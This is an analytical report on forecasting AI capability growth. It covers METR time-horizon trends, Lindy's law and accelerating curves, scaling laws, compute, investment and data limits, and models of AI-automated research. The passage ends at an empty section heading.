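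The essay's positive argument is Lindy's law, which gave the AI trend a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years. That figure assumes that the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's life. The trend was seven years old, so it would end within two years only if more than seven ninths of its life had already passed, and the chance of that is two ninths.

The essay says such a trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula makes extremely long lives so likely. For example, it gives this trend a 7 per cent chance of lasting another 93 years. A mean of seven years requires a distribution in which long lives are rarer, such as the square of the essay's formula, where the chance of lasting *s* more years is (7/(7 + s))². The chance of an end within two years then rises to 40 per cent.

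The start date matters even more. The essay mentions 2017 as an alternative to 2019, and it also says that counting should start from the trend's last change of shape. METR's horizons began to grow faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, 20 months before the essay came out in May 2026.

| Assumption | Chance of a change within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|
| Trend began in 2017 | 18% | 9 years |
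| Trend began in 2019 (the essay's choice) | 22% | 7 years |
| Trend began in 2019, mean of 7 years left | 40% | 2.9 years |
| Trend last changed in September 2024 | 55% | 20 months |

The answer ranges from 18 to 55 per cent, depending on choices the rule doesn't specify. The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down when it changes. This one sped up in 2024.

The essay reasonably argues that anyone who forecasts a plateau should either model the causes of growth or explain why Lindy's law should not apply. Ge and colleagues modelled the causes, but 15 data points were too few to determine the model's ceilings.

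### Signs that growth has sped up

When METR re-estimated its horizons in January 2026, the doubling time depended heavily on which models it counted.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Faster-than-exponential growth would make doubling times shrink like this, but so would a single change of pace in 2024 with steady exponential growth before and after it, because the periods overlap and all three include the models released since 2024. The 89-day figure is probably also somewhat too short, because METR made these estimates before it corrected its regression in March. The reanalysis's later figure of 4.3 months is about 131 days.

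Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves forecast four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, recorded how far it missed the results of the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

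On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

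METR's horizons fit two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which means two periods of exponential growth, the second faster than the first. Some curves that accelerate continuously fit almost as well on particular measures, and Epoch AI says it can't give a precise growth rate. It also warns that the three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

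Ge and colleagues attribute the speed-up to much the same cause as Epoch AI does, and they expect its effect to wear off, as the effect of any single invention does. In Epoch AI's data, the faster pace had lasted about a year and a half by April 2026, which doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

Part of the speed-up may come from the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. A model therefore has to improve much less to get from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold rise. Frontier models passed through the two-to-30-minute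 range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of the growth in those two years required less improvement than the chart suggests.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, about a year apart, the frontier horizon rose from one hour to 12. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every three months. All of them were above 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't account for them. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend either.

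Some observers think progress sped up again in early 2026. A forecaster who now works at METR published predictions for the year on 14 January, and a month later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative". Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months after that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that Anthropic might be leading an acceleration but that it was "too early to tell". Two models are too few to establish a new trend, especially when METR can give only a lower bound for one of them.

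### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, shows what can go wrong when people extrapolate a speed-up. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent of their weight to a curve on which each doubling of the 80% horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Added together, infinitely many such doublings take only 45 months:

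4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The forecasters started from 15 minutes, but starting from 15 nanoseconds would give the same date.

A computational physicist who worked through the forecasters' code objected to this property, and objected more strongly to the lack of evidence for the curve. The forecasters had not explained why each doubling should take exactly 10 per cent less time than the one before. That figure is one of the most important numbers in the model, but at first their simulations included no uncertainty about it. The physicist also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 one curve reached infinity and the other reached a horizon of only a few months. One of the forecasters accepted several of the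 criticisms and revised the model.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) answers the objection that capability can't become infinite. People who use curves that reach infinity at a finite date expect them to fail before then, just as people who use exponentials expect growth to meet a limit eventually. If the limit is many orders of magnitude away, an accelerating curve could describe a very large rise in capability before it breaks down. This is a fair defence of accelerating curves in general, but evidence for this one is still missing. The 2026 reanalysis also fitted a curve of this kind to METR's data and found that the data gave practically no information about when it would reach infinity.

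The first year of data would hardly have helped to distinguish this accelerating curve from an ordinary exponential. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes in February 2025. A year later, doubling every 4.5 months would give 95 minutes, and the accelerating curve would give 115. METR's 80% horizons depend too much on the choice of success curve to settle a difference of 20 minutes. Its figures for Opus 4.6 imply about 70 minutes, a little below both projections.

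After the release of GPT-5, one of the scenario's authors agreed in the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*. The author also conceded that the published chart showed a simplified version of the model, and argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original. Both the criticism and the defence were premature because the curves are so similar in their early years.

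### What each curve would mean for 2027

Every curve in the table below starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. The levelling curve has a ceiling of 50 hours, which is only an example because the data don't determine one. It would double every 131 days far below that ceiling, but at 12 hours its doubling time is already about 172 days. The accelerating curve starts with a doubling time of about 131 days, and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, as in *AI 2027*.

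| Curve | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2027 | Doubling time, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling, 50-hour ceiling | 33 hours | 46 hours | about 5 years |
| Exponential, 196 days | 39 hours | 140 hours | 196 days |
| Exponential, 131 days | 71 hours | 490 hours | 131 days |
| Accelerating | 84 hours | 1,800 hours | about 2 months |
| Exponential, 89 days | 160 hours | 2,800 hours | 89 days |

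The levelling curve gives a horizon of little more than a working week by the end of 2027, the middle exponential about 12 working weeks, and the accelerating curve most of a working year. All five curves are compatible with Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more in April 2026.

The doubling time matters as much as the shape of the curve. An ordinary exponential that doubles every 89 days stays ahead of the accelerating curve until after 2027, and one that doubles every 196 days is barely distinguishable from the levelling curve at the end of 2026. A single horizon, however long, therefore can't show which kind of curve AI is following. Several reliable measurements in a row would be needed to show whether the doubling time was getting longer, staying the same or getting shorter. But even the lowest figure in the table for the end of 2026 is above 30 hours, the length of the longest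 of the 228 tasks METR used for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

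## How long compute, money and better algorithms can sustain the growth

Past scores can't show which curve AI will follow, but much of the growth comes from inputs that people can count, such as chips, money, electricity and data. Scaling laws connect these inputs to the quality of a model. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how far its predictions miss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss, *L*, falls as a power of the training compute, *C*:

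L = (C0 / C)^0.05

*C0* is a constant that depends on details such as the text. Because the exponent is one twentieth, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls to |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Steady gains require exponentially growing inputs. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first halving takes about eight and a half years. The second takes as long, but by the end of it a training run needs a trillion times the original compute.

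The formula can't hold forever, because Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to flatten out before it reached zero. The textbook version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor, L∞:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Even a perfect model would have some loss, since nobody can predict exactly which words a writer will choose. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies find an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out this floor. With a floor, a small percentage fall in total loss can be a large percentage fall in avoidable loss, the part above the floor. If the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a fall to 1.85 cuts total loss by only 7.5 per cent but halves the avoidable loss.

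### Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks scaling laws show how badly AI scales. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before. He argues that progress has been fast because companies have been willing to multiply their spending, and that progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures.

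Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* in February 2026. His reasoning starts from a change in how developers train models. Until 2024, nearly all the compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. To build reasoning models, developers added a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for solving problems, usually ones whose answers a computer can check.

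Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand because it started so small. Tripling it adds 2 per cent to the total training budget when it takes up 1 per cent, but doubles the total when it takes up half. Ord thought developers had room for about a tenfold increase before reinforcement learning matched pre-training, and then perhaps another tenfold. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, but then they pay more every time someone uses it. Ord expected scaling to matter perhaps half as much as before, though he allowed that a new method might revive it.

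The usual reply is that a small fall in error can produce a large gain in useful work. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, a model that makes half as many mistakes per step can complete a task twice as long. They also found that larger models could carry out many more steps, with no sign of diminishing returns, though they compared at most four sizes of any one model.

This reply works only if mistakes fall much faster than loss. If halving the mistakes took a million times the compute, as halving the loss does, each doubling of task length would be unaffordable. Mistakes do seem to fall faster. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's o3 used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4. By Kaplan's formula, that increase would lower loss by 5 per cent, yet o3's time horizon was 35 times as long as GPT-4's.

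However, much of that gain came from reasoning rather than scale. It is therefore evidence against judging AI by its loss, but weak evidence that more compute alone will keep increasing the length of tasks AI can complete at the same rate. Ord himself accepts that AI's practical value may scale much better than the technical measures do.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the performance bought by a dollar spent on chips has grown about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Together, these would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year.

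Developers have also lengthened their training runs, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop at about nine months, which frontier models should reach around 2027 (with a range of 2025 to 2029). A developer planning a longer run would probably do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

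The models that use the most compute are not always the best. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. In a rough example from Epoch AI, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the training that came afterwards. New reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, so $20 million plus $2 million would have been enough. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and more experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors.

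Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would again need more compute, which looks right, although OpenAI has not published the figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. There are plans to bring 400,000 chips online for what comes next.

### Chips, memory and electricity

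The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the total at the end of 2025.

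The two companies' share of the world's compute can't exceed 100 per cent. If they start at 20 per cent and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total triples, they reach about 80 per cent in just under five years. If the total grows only as fast as chip sales do now, 2.5-fold a year, they reach it in about three. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

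Rising prices suggest that supply is already tight. The cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in the year partly because it expected to pay more for components. Chips and memory were both becoming more expensive at the time, and higher memory prices reduce how much extra compute a larger budget can buy.

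Electricity limits how fast data centres can be built before it limits how much can be built in total. The largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build. Most of the gigawatt sites that will train models in 2028 must therefore already be under construction or start soon.

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Tripling every year until the end of 2030 would bring them to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average output of all the power stations in the United States. OpenAI does not plan to build that much. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its growth is already slowing to 2.5-fold a year. More efficient chips would still let its computing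 power grow faster than its electricity use.

### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2025. In spring 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined forecast as of the end of October at $720–740 billion. Microsoft had just cut its figure by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, could add up to $88 billion and bring the total to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

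If the four companies kept raising their spending by 77 per cent a year, they would spend about $2.3 trillion in 2028:

725 × 1.77 × 1.77 = 2,271

Until recently they could pay for this from their own businesses. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Spending was 93 per cent higher than a year earlier, but cash from operations had grown by only 24 per cent. The table below shows that cash scaled up to a full year and growing by 24 per cent a year.

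| Year | Capital spending | Cash from operations | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | $660 billion | $60 billion |
| 2027 | $1,280 billion | $820 billion | $460 billion |
| 2028 | $2,270 billion | $1,020 billion | $1,250 billion |

Lenders and shareholders would have to cover the shortfall, and they may not want to. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. On 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worry about AI spending. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue.

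Larger companies can still raise money, and Meta plans to sell nearly $100 billion of shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be a very large rise, but somewhat less than 77 per cent.

The revenue needed to justify this spending depends on how long the equipment lasts and what it costs to run. Suppose it lasts five years and half the revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs. The $4.3 trillion that the four companies would spend from 2026 to 2028 would then have to bring in about $1.7 trillion a year to break even. That is about two-thirds of the combined current annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX.

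AI companies earn far less than this, though their revenue is growing very fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. If revenue of $45 billion grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic's did in 2025, it would pass $1.7 trillion in about 19 months. Hardly any business has kept up such a pace for long, and Epoch AI considers the even faster growth of early 2026 almost certainly unsustainable.

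OpenAI argues that continued investment makes sense because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next round of compute. It has an obvious interest in investors believing this. The argument works only if the models' value grows about as fast as their cost. One participant in Ord's discussion noted that if a model earned the hourly wage of the people it replaced, a task twice as long would be worth only twice as much, which wouldn't pay for more than twice the compute. But the participant thought that assumption was too simple. A model that can do a whole job unsupervised may well be worth more than two models that can each do half of it.

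### Data

More compute is of little use without more data. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they enlarged either the model or the dataset and held the other fixed. DeepMind found in 2022 that the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, a result known as the Chinchilla rule, which replaced Kaplan's advice. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore needs ten times as much text, and developers have already collected much of what is on the internet.

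*Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 calculations to train and that those of 2028 will take 2 × 10^28, some 15 times as many. It expects the 2026 models to have enough data and the 2028 models to need 4.5 times as much as they will have. The post estimates that the increase in compute, together with a more efficient model design, would bring a 30-fold gain with enough data, and perhaps a 20-fold gain with the shortage.

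Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI says the time needed to design these problems is one of the limits on how quickly developers can expand such training. Developers can also use one model to write training data for another, which eases the shortage in subjects where someone can check the results.

### Better algorithms

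As methods improve, developers need less compute for the same result. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from about threefold to 60-fold, too wide a range for them all to be measuring the same thing.

Some improvements matter more for large models than for small ones. Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. With a thousand times the compute, their rule calls for a model about 155 times as large but only 6.5 times the data, while the Chinchilla rule calls for 32 times as much of each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the compute saved by switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's depends on the size of the training run. An estimate from small experiments could therefore differ from one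 based on frontier models, even if both were correct.

Estimates also differ because they measure different results. The reasoning methods cut pre-training needs about tenfold on certain benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that the reduction varies from one benchmark to another. An estimate based on mathematics problems will be higher than one based on predicting ordinary text.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on whose compute they include. A small model distilled from a stronger one looks very efficient if the estimate leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model outside the company to learn from. The lower estimates are therefore a safer guide to how fast the frontier can advance, and the higher ones to how little compute others need to catch up.

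Ord objects, in a piece published by Forethought, that better algorithms don't change the scaling law itself. If halving the loss takes a million times as much compute, a method that cuts the compute needed to a third will still need a million times as much for the next halving. The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is a partial exception, because it saves a larger fraction of the compute in larger runs. But Ord is right that a one-off saving, however large, doesn't sustain growth, so developers have to keep finding new ones.

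### How earlier predictions of a wall fared

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025, and some concluded that scaling had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of ever larger models, which seemed to support the sceptics.

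They were partly right about pre-training, which had become an expensive way to make models better at the work customers wanted, but wrong about AI as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The second figure suggests that without the new method, AI capability would have kept growing, but at less than half the speed.

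In early 2025, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the then-current rate for only one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI concluded that the exceptional progress of 2024 and 2025 might soon slow. Its index showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the two years don't end until early 2027. Ord's forecast also starts in 2027, and he expected only a slight slowdown before then, so the past year's results hardly test his forecast.

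### A plateau, slower growth and a pause

None of these limits would make AI plateau in the next few years. A company that stops increasing its budget still buys chips every year, and each new generation provides more computing power for the same money. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* calculates that with flat investment, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware would still raise effective compute 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

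The slowdown would still be noticeable. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as the scaling laws suggest, and effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year, then slowing to 4.2-fold a year would cut annual progress to about half (log 4.2 / log 15 is 0.53). Epoch AI's index would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14. Time horizons would still grow exponentially, but they would double every eight months instead of every 4.3.

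Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, expects a sharper slowdown. He thinks that between about 2029 and 2032 funding will stop growing so fast, and compute will then grow mainly because chips get cheaper. Progress would be about a third as fast, so an improvement that recently took two and a half years would take about eight. He describes this as slower progress and not a plateau.

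Whether progress falls to a half or a third of its present pace depends largely on algorithms. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute, so the threefold yearly gain may not continue if the budget stays flat. The gain could also increase if AI systems take over much of the research.

Epoch AI says in its overview that the trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". It is more cautious in its May analysis of the leading developers. Once these developers have taken most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. But it sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029 if compute growth slows.

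Amodei has urged developers to slow down. If they chose to pause their largest training runs, builders could still finish data centres and researchers could still improve algorithms, provided that investors kept paying. When training resumed, the first new model could be a much larger step than usual. Epoch AI saw a milder case in 2025, when the training compute of the best models grew slowly while companies kept adding chips, and it warned that growth could "come back with a vengeance". On a graph of released models, a pause would at first look the same as a plateau, but developers would be accumulating chips that they were not using for training.

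## Whether AI that does AI research keeps growth going or speeds it up

If AI companies stopped raising their budgets, further progress would depend mostly on better algorithms, which take research to find. So far, the companies have hired more researchers and given them more chips every year. AI that does research could replace that growth, or add enough to it to speed up progress.

Many people call this recursive self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two researchers at METR, point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others use it only for development without humans. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), they and seven other economists therefore ask the narrower question of whether AI can reach a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if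 nobody adds researchers or chips.

### Three outcomes from one model

The paper starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same result. *R* is research effort, and λ is how strongly progress responds to it. If λ is one half, four times the effort only doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as *A* rises, and θ is a constant.

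With constant effort, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because more efficient algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

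| β | Growth | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Speeds up | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | Exponential | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | Slows down | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

When β is 0.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so *A* would have to run into some limit first. When β is 1.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but *A* never reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI's index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. With constant training compute, it would therefore curve upwards if β were 0.5, rise in a straight line if β were 1 and rise more and more slowly if β were 1.5.

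### People, experiments and easy gains

AI does not yet do all the research, and the work left to people limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If coding takes half of all research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude began to write most of the company's code and human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

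Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. They also use a standard result from economics: if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much a small increase in that input adds to output. Suppose researchers account for a third of research spending and chips for the rest. Having ten times as many researchers, human or AI, with the same chips would then multiply research effort by only about 2.2 (10^(1/3)). In Jones's model, *R* would rise with A^(1/3), and growth would speed up only if λ/3 exceeded β.

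The limit would be looser if better algorithms also made experiments need less computing power, and tighter if no amount of thinking could replace an experiment. A 2025 attempt to measure how well researchers and chips can replace each other was inconclusive.

Some improvements also run out quickly. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. If training consists of two processes that need equal compute and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that fade. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples.

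METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People had already found most of the easy improvements, so the test is better evidence of how well the models find hard ones than of how well they would improve a new algorithm that nobody has tuned.

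### How strong the feedback is

Researchers have tried to estimate λ/β from the history of software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), simulates this feedback with a fixed number of chips. The results depend mainly on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over all of it, on λ/β, and on how much further software can improve.

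These papers are not independent evidence, because both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, according to Davidson and Houlden. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of their paper objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five lab employees. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1, and the data were poor.

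When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the ratio 1. They estimate that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. With a ratio of 1, the next point takes 15 per cent more research effort to come as quickly as the last. AI progress therefore becomes self-sustaining if each one-point improvement in a model adds at least 15 per cent to research effort.

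Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The best Claude model in the paper, Opus 4.8, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on productivity when it came out in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), well short of 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that research output rises by less than the productivity of individual researchers. But they expect the effect of each point to grow, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

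The result depends heavily on its inputs. In the table, the strength of the loop is the gain per point divided by the gain needed, so a loop with a strength above 1 is self-sustaining. Research effort triples each year in every case.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
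| 4-fold | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

All three growth rates come from published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Naam concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. That is close to the top row, so sceptics and believers can use the same kind of model and disagree mainly about how much AI helps. Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

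A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. At 0.56, each gain that people and chips produce leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, which leads to another:

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3

Algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback. The pace would then level off, and it would fall if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. The calculation leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips.

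### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls AI "leading", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

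Anthropic calculated the index from its own Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller because supervising it takes time.

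OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. These figures are also self-reported, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

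Naam takes OpenAI's task data as evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of research. This is a fair reading of how much agents do alone, but AI doesn't have to work alone to speed up research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

The best independent test of whole research projects supports Naam. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may judge other people's attempts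 at their own questions harshly. But these judges knew the problems better than ordinary reviewers would.

AI's judgment also shows signs of improving. Anthropic compared AI with human researchers on deciding what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own models, and choosing the next step is easier than choosing a question worth months of work.

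### Whether AI progress has begun to accelerate

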